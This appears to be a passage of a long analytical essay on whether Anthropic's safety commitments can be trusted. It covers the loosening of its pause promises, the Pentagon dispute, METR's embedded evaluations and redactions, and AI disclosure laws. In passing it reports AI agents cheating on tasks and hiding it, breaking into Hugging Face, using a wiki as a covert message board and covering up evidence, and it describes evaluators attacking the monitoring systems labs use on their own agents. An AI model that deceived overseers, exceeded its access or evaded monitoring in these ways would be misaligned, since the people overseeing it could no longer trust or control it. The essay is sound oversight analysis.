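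Every other developer, including the least careful, can also argue that it can't stop alone. If they all accept that argument, none of them will stop, however dangerous the models become. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and wants governments to solve it by regulating every developer. That is reasonable, but a company that says it can't stop alone has to be judged partly on how hard it works for rules that would make it stop.

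The argument is also much stronger against a pause of several years than against a short delay, because rivals could overtake a company that stopped for years but would gain much less from a delay of six weeks. Anthropic could have kept a promise to delay briefly and dropped only the promise of an open-ended pause.

Some critics hope that a company that paused alone would alarm governments into acting. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate the company would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a lone pause could be right in other circumstances, and says he has a private document describing them. Publishing that document would help outsiders more than most of what Anthropic has published, because they could check whether those circumstances had arrived.

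### What Anthropic had said would justify a change

A company can make an honest promise with exceptions if it states the exceptions in advance. Alexander's question of what evidence would change the plan had a fairly clear answer in 2023, but the answer became looser over time.

| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards were not ready | How other developers' conduct could change this |
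|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and after consulting governments |
| May 2025 | Use temporary measures that gave equal protection, or else restrict the model and pause training of equally capable ones | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones and so posed a serious risk to the world |
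| February 2026 | No general promise to pause or delay | Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, or if every relevant rival could make a strong safety case and Anthropic's safeguards were weaker |

In a 2023 footnote about how to measure a model's danger, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. By the time of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), another footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards because of a rival, but required it then to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act.

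Anthropic did not use that exception when it changed the whole policy in February 2026. The published exception depended on what a particular rival had done or was about to do, but Anthropic acted on a forecast. It feared that careful developers would pause while others raced ahead, and wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Critics who say that Anthropic dropped the promise when it began to restrict the company are nearly right, because Anthropic expected that a model would soon force a long pause, though none had yet.

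Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that if Anthropic had waited until the last moment, other developers would have learned that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Changing a rule well before a particular model depends on it is better than changing it eight days before a launch. But the board could always amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so outsiders should never have treated it as binding in the way a law or contract is.

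The two remaining promises to delay are unlikely to matter soon. Several developers are close to the frontier, so Anthropic will rarely have a clear lead. It also acknowledges that it often won't know enough about its rivals' safeguards. Karnofsky himself expects this part of the policy to do little good or harm.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that the threshold for AI research means doubling the pace of AI progress overall, not doubling researchers' productivity. Some of the changes tightened the policy, and later that month Anthropic gave its trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

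### The Defense Department's ultimatum

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 the department was using Claude on classified networks and wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military work but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

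On 24 February, the day Anthropic published its new safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to end the contract, to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to force it to comply under a Cold War law on defence production. Amodei publicly refused two days later. On Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which is normally meant for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department and said the deal included similar limits.

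Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. As of that ruling, Anthropic could not get Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies while the cases continued.

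At its maximum, the contract was worth less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. The label put far more at risk because military contractors might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Amodei had heard the threat before he refused, so his refusal is better evidence of conviction than the decision to hold back Claude in 2022.

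Refusing also had advantages. Claude reached number one among free apps in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Giving in would have angered many employees, and some might have left. Amodei had also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and any supplier might refuse to let its product be used in a way that was unsafe. Even so, a company interested only in revenue would probably have looked harder for vague wording that both sides could accept.

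Officials also had a serious argument. They said that they did not intend to carry out illegal surveillance, and that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use what they buy. Someone who agrees with them can still accept that Anthropic's refusal was sincere. But the dispute was about what the government might do with Claude, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a similar loss because its own model was too dangerous to build.

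### Keeping Mythos from the public

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

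The danger was real. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

The size of the sacrifice is harder to establish. Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, Mythos, and gave competitors time to catch up. But Mythos was expensive to run, and some commentators suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer it widely. Restricting access also made it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its answers. And by announcing that Mythos was too powerful to sell to ordinary customers, Anthropic advertised it to large companies. An outsider would need the company's forecasts of sales and computing capacity to know how much it sacrificed.

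No threshold in the February policy covered hacking, and the 2025 version had listed it only as a subject for further study. No specific promise therefore governed Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. The decision is slightly better evidence of what its leaders wanted than following a rule would have been, but it gives outsiders less reason to expect the same choice next time.

Anthropic held back another model in November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. A pause in "general release", as Eadicicco (2026) describes it in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, does not by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them internally.

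Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, so investors do not seem to have thought it would be expensive. But investors may have feared a longer delay or a serious accident, so the jump does not prove that the delay cost nothing. Nolan also notes growing criticism from AI safety advocates, which gave the company another reason to act. Still, Anthropic delayed the release without waiting for its rivals to agree, which weakens its case for having dropped the promise to make short delays.

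### Good values and wrong estimates

Anthropic's leaders have made some real sacrifices, and the Defense Department refusal is hard to explain by revenue alone. They have also loosened rules that could have made the company fall behind the frontier. They may have acted this way because they sincerely believed that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, or because they mainly wanted to stay there and would make sacrifices for safety only if these didn't put that position at risk. These motives are hard to tell apart because Anthropic counts its own success as a contribution to safety.

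Like Clifford's shipowner, Anthropic's leaders could be sincere and still have misjudged the risk. Suppose two companies with the same values will each release a model only if they think its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. One estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000 and releases its model. The other estimates 1 in 2,000 for an equally dangerous model and waits. If the second company is right, the first has released a model that is too dangerous by its own standard.

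In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the November delay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments and is not fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Careful work may well reduce the risk, but a company's willingness to do that work does not show how much risk is left.

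Karnofsky hopes that Anthropic will find it easier to report risks honestly now that a frightening result no longer triggers an automatic pause. This is plausible because staff have less reason to avoid such a result, but managers who receive one also have less reason to pause development. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the company's estimates to tell which effect is stronger.

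## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A few outsiders have seen some of the private evidence behind developers' estimates of risk. The best-documented case is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR cannot stop a developer from proceeding, but it can say publicly whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. It has done so several times since 2025, after reading documents unavailable to the public.

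### From testing models to reading private reports

METR grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in late 2023. It regularly tests models shortly before release. But employees may have been using a model for months by then, and an AI can do harm inside the company that built it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage the risk, according to its *Updates* page.

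A test can also give the wrong answer, because a model may cheat on a task or do badly on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating but helped show that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. METR also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading, though here it was relying on what the company told it.

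METR then began to review companies' own arguments. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed that argument. METR read drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, and got further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance, but warned that its methods would not stand up to a developer trying to game the review.

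In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, with access to five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. A METR staff member also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's separate pilot assessment of the risk from agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it notes.

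### A correct conclusion without enough evidence

In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence given for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

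Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. In its summary, Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one person's missing answer as a negative one.

The small sample probably mattered more than the miscount, although the miscount sounds worse. In an invented example, a company asks ten employees chosen at random whether a model could do their job. Nine say no and one leaves the question blank. From nine answers, a standard calculation can rule out only that more than about 28 percent of all staff would say yes. If the company counts the blank as a tenth no, the limit falls to about 26 percent. Either way, many employees could still think the model could replace them.

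METR also thought the argument had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, and that this speed-up could be dangerous too. By the autumn this had become the main question.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. It had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that the model had automated any key field. That is reasonable evidence that the risk was low, but the lack of reports was not yet evidence when Anthropic released the model. As Clifford argued about the shipowner, a ship's safe return does not show that its owner had good reason to send it out.

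However, Anthropic may have had better reasons than it gave. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the company relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work and did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Anthropic could therefore have defended a well-founded belief badly, and a reader of the public report could not distinguish that from a belief based on little evidence.

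The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published a second review covering the changes. It recommended that people read the first review, which assessed Anthropic's original version. This is useful because outsiders could not tell from a corrected report alone what the company had got wrong.

### The OpenAI incident and the September pledges

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for closer access. It happened during internal training and testing, so a check on the finished model would have come too late. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes another such incident, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working together on tasks. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before anyone outside did. An evaluator with an office in the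 company and the right to report incidents might have shortened the delay.

METR later investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September. Outsiders who investigate after an incident must rely on the records the company kept. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which would make those records less reliable.

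In mid-September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to catch up. Among other things, he proposed that every frontier developer take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for anyone else.

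Seven months earlier, Anthropic had said it could not commit to its strictest safety recommendations on its own. Its pledge to host outside evaluators is compatible with that position, because hosting them does not let a rival overtake the company, whereas a long pause might. For the same reason, the pledge is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

Two other chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, quickly responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). A few days later, an open letter from evaluators also cited posts by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as calls to embed outsiders.

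Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but asks why the industry should set its own pace. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A company in the lead does stand to gain if everyone slows down together. This does not explain why competitors who were behind welcomed the idea, though a friendly post commits a company to very little until it has agreed terms with an evaluator.

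### How much faster Anthropic was moving

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR was already conducting its most detailed study of the company, which ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly six months' work for one person.

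METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company had said publicly in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

Anthropic had also written a private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less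 than two".

The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the overall pace of progress. The public statement matched the company's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. Anthropic can't easily defend that omission as protecting secrets, because a competitor learns nothing from an admission of uncertainty. Anthropic could have redacted the admission but let it become public in November.

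METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should come before the danger does. But a company that is slow to admit it has crossed one loses some of the time the warning was supposed to give it.

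METR published its own estimate on the same day. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
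| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark score, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same score with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The benchmark score comes from an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. The interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about as well. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the figure in the last row may be low because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

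METR's estimate does not directly contradict Anthropic's public claim in August. Anthropic was comparing research with AI to research without it. METR compared the pace of improvement in October with the pace in an earlier period, and things other than AI may have changed in between. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase is due to AI, then AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.6 if it is 3 times. These figures are rough, and the true effect would be larger because staff were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period.

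News coverage omitted some of that detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR's evidence was strongest for work that a computer can grade. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that nobody knows how well the findings apply to messier problems, but still considers the result significant. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

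Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company would not be moving 12 times faster, because some work does not depend on staff speed. For example, a hypothetical project might need five weeks of staff time and five weeks of waiting for a model to train. If AI made the staff 12 times faster, the project would still take about 5.4 weeks, which is less than a doubling in speed.

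In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the amount of code researchers produced to estimate how coding agents affected their individual output. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR, who had much of the same information, disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

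### Whether the mistakes lean one way

Both the miscounted survey answer and the wording of the August report made Anthropic's situation look a little safer than it was. A long run of mistakes in the same direction would be better evidence of bias than a single mistake, which is almost no evidence because anyone can make one.

The test treats each mistake like a coin toss. If a company's mistakes are honest accidents, each equally likely to favour it or count against it, the chance that two out of two favour it is 1 in 4. For four out of four it is 1 in 16, and for five out of five it is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent. So an outsider who wants less than a 5 percent chance of accusing an unbiased company needs at least five mistakes, all in the company's favour. If one counts against the company, the outsider needs eight in total, because seven or more out of eight would favour it by luck about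 3.5 percent of the time.

That is the most favourable case for the test, and three things make it harder in practice.

A safety evaluator is more likely to notice that a company has understated a risk than that it has overstated one. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 80 percent of the mistakes reviewers catch would favour the company even if it were unbiased. Reviewers would then need to find fourteen mistakes in a row that favour the company to keep the chance of falsely accusing an unbiased company below 5 percent.

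The mistakes also have to be separate. Anthropic's public wording in August and its view that it had not crossed the warning threshold both depend on the same estimate, so they should count as one case. The wording was arguably a choice of emphasis rather than an error.

Finally, the outsider has to decide which answer would be convenient for the developer before seeing the estimate, because afterward it is possible to find a motive for either one. Anthropic had reasons to prefer a low estimate of its speed, because a high one would put it over its own threshold. But it was also preparing to sell shares, and investors like to hear that a company is getting faster. Amodei's September essay stressed how fast AI was moving, a month after the risk report had played it down.

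Another apparent case shows why the starting assumption matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed, in the same August report, that the programs meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on the contractor chats for eleven months. This lapse was serious and made the company's work less safe. But accidental failures of safeguards nearly always leave too little protection rather than too much, so the direction of this one is no evidence of bias. Anthropic's disclosure counts slightly in its favour, as does its decision to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

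That leaves one clear error and one slanted choice of words, which is far too few. The test could still become useful if evaluators collected more data. METR already sees several drafts of a company's report and describes how its own reviews changed between versions. It could also list every correction it asks for, however small, and say whether each one raises or lowers the estimate of risk. After a few years of risk reports, there might be enough cases to test. It would also be worth listing METR's own mistakes, which might lean toward the company that gives it access or toward finding something alarming enough to publish.

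A consistent lean would not show that anyone had lied, because motivated reasoning, like that of the auditors in the experiment, is usually unconscious.

### What the evaluators asked for and what they got

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who often disagree about how dangerous AI is. Many others run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the proposal, but most of the conditions would make it harder for evaluators to do poor work.

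The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic.

| What the letter asks for | What happened at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control | METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models |
| Several evaluation organisations, which report how their views differ | METR did the study alone and reported that its own team was not unanimous |
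| Publication of findings and evidence, with redactions limited in time and to critical interests | Anthropic could remove any non-public information |
| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives an unflattering report | METR's funding did not come from Anthropic, but the company controlled its access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the use of unreleased models |

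In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) describes the October arrangement as giving METR researchers the same access as employees. That is closer to the letter's last condition than the terms of the eleven-week study were, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access for the study than it expected. METR received test scores for models Anthropic had not released, and the date each became available to most employees. Those dates matter because an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor.

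METR has spent less time inside OpenAI. In October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, attacked the system OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, with one person. By early November it had published nothing about OpenAI comparable to the eleven-week study.

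Evaluators who attack a monitoring system create their own evidence, because each attack either gets through or doesn't. They have to trust the company mainly about whether it really uses the system they attacked. The eleven-week study instead depended on records that Anthropic supplied and on about fifteen interviews with its staff. In interviews, staff can explain what a number means and suggest explanations nobody thought to measure. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said that people now tried many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. But the interviews covered only a small part of a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

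Candid, one-on-one conversations with staff, as proposed in the letter, would help here. They would help more if evaluators chose whom to talk to, since even an honest manager may suggest the colleagues who best explain the company's position.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had a redaction right, meaning a contractual right to remove from the published report anything that was not already public. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

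METR's one protection was that it could say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Less of the evidence reached the public than in the spring, when METR said that, with noted exceptions, the four companies had withheld nothing else important. Anthropic may have become more secretive, but METR was also asking about something more sensitive. Some of the best evidence of how fast a company is improving probably also reveals its methods. As evaluators get closer to those methods, they can expect to publish less of what they see.

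Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that removing it made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

There is a real safety argument for the redactions as well as a commercial one. If AI is already advancing too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would make things worse. But the same redactions would benefit a company that cared only about keeping its lead, so readers can infer little about the motive from them. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

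How much a reader should rely on METR's statement depends on whether METR would have said something different if the facts had been different. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Anthropic has crossed its warning threshold, and that METR would call a crossing plausible 70 percent of the time if it had happened and 20 percent of the time if it had not. METR's statement should then raise the outsider's estimate to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.20), or about 78 percent. METR's criticisms in May and November suggest that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings, though both times it also accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low.

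METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. This makes secrecy a bigger problem, because a second group of experts might have read the same evidence differently. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access; outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without the data.

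Under the letter, redactions would expire. A method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and METR could then publish what it had seen. But if METR is right about the pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so year-old evidence would describe a company that had since changed a lot. To get a check sooner, Anthropic could let a second organisation read the redacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would reveal nothing new to competitors.

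### Whether METR is independent enough

The harshest criticism came a few days after Amodei's essay, when *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concluded that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with ties like these would have to turn the job down.

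METR's financial ties to AI companies are less direct. It refuses cash from them but accepts free use of their models, which can be worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND. According to Gyges, the money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic and whose former chief executive is Holden Karnofsky. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood where the $10 million would end up, but admits that this is impossible to prove. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing any one grant of that size. It is less clear whether it could survive offending a whole circle of donors who know one another.

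These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong. As in virology, most people with the expertise to do the work have friends or former colleagues in the field. METR's critical reviews are also hard to reconcile with the idea that it is doing Anthropic a favour. But its ties might affect which questions it asks, and readers can't see which ones it left out. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the letter recommends, addresses this better than trying to find one with no connections.

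Gyges also thinks that METR is far too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that METR could watch the whole company, but an evaluator can learn a lot by thoroughly checking a few important claims. In its May review, METR found a mistake in a survey without reading every document at Anthropic.

The comparison with bank supervisors is harder to defend. Supervisors work for the government, which can punish a bank that hides things from them, and they do not need the bank's permission to stay or return. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Amodei's pledge gives evaluators a way to find problems, but it does not oblige the company to act on what they find. State laws that will require outside audits of the largest developers could partly fill these gaps.

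Until then, an embedded evaluator's influence depends on who hears its concerns. The letter asks companies to let evaluators communicate with company boards promptly and without filtering. At Anthropic, the directors, who can order a delay, would then hear an evaluator's doubts before managers could summarise them.

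## Regulators, disclosure laws and employees who speak out

METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, but governments can demand information whether or not a company agrees. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that apply to frontier developers. Most of these laws require companies to describe their precautions. Only the EU's rules give officials much authority to decide whether those precautions are good enough.

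### What developers must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first of the state laws and the template for the others. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could be dangerous and what it does if so. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment for each new model it releases. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

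New York's RAISE Act requires the same kind of framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit. The EU regulates general-purpose models under its 2024 AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Models above 10^26 operations from developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | General-purpose models, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations |
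| Company publishes | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to officials |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
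| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | None every year, but the European Commission can appoint experts to test a model |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, mostly starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 |
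| Can a regulator stop a release? | No | Not for being unsafe | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

Law firms disagree about when the Illinois law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives January 2028 as the effective date for the whole law, but Latham & Watkins (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) say that most of it takes effect in January 2027 and that the audits start a year later.

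New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. If a company's filing is current, the rule doesn't let officials act against it for operating a dangerous model.

The European Commission comes much closer to having real power over developers. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, and keeping a model off the European market would not stop a company from training it in California or selling it elsewhere. Companies also have until August 2027 to make older models comply with the rules.

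The penalties differ even more than the powers. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or $1 million about every 38 minutes. Three percent of that annual revenue is $420 million. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, and a company might fear the publicity more than the penalty, but no large developer would delay a valuable model just to avoid paying $1 million.

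### Which incidents officials hear about

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much disclosure laws depend on their definitions. Because nobody was hurt, it would count as a critical safety incident under SB 53 mainly if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, but OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the other conditions were met.

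When the deadline starts also matters, because OpenAI understood only in July what its engineers had first seen in May. California's 15 days run from when a company discovers an incident, which suggests a July start. New York's 72 hours can start once a company has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. Under New York's law, a regulator could argue for a May start, so a company has less to gain from investigating slowly.

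The public will learn little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report might explain how to repeat an attack. But the main duties apply only to large companies, and there are few of them, so even careful totals may either reveal who was involved or provide almost no information.

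### A weak threshold that the developer meets

Suppose that, under its framework, a developer will hold back a model only if at least half of a group of untrained volunteers can use it to write a workable plan for making a dangerous virus. In the company's test, 8 of 20 volunteers (40 percent) succeed, compared with 1 of 20 who have only a search engine, so the company releases the model and publishes an accurate summary. A second developer has set its limit at 10 percent. In its test, 3 of 20 volunteers (15 percent) succeed, and it releases the model anyway. These numbers are invented.

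In California, only the second developer has clearly broken the law, even though the first has the more dangerous model. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty from a company that fails to follow its own framework, but it does not set the thresholds in that framework. This gives every developer a reason to promise less, because a stricter rule is easier to break.

The attorney general could act against the first developer if it had made a materially false or misleading statement about the risk, for example by telling the public the model gave volunteers no meaningful help. SB 53 excuses such a statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerity alone is no defence. But the rule covers what a company says about the danger, so a company that sets a reckless threshold and describes it accurately does not break it.

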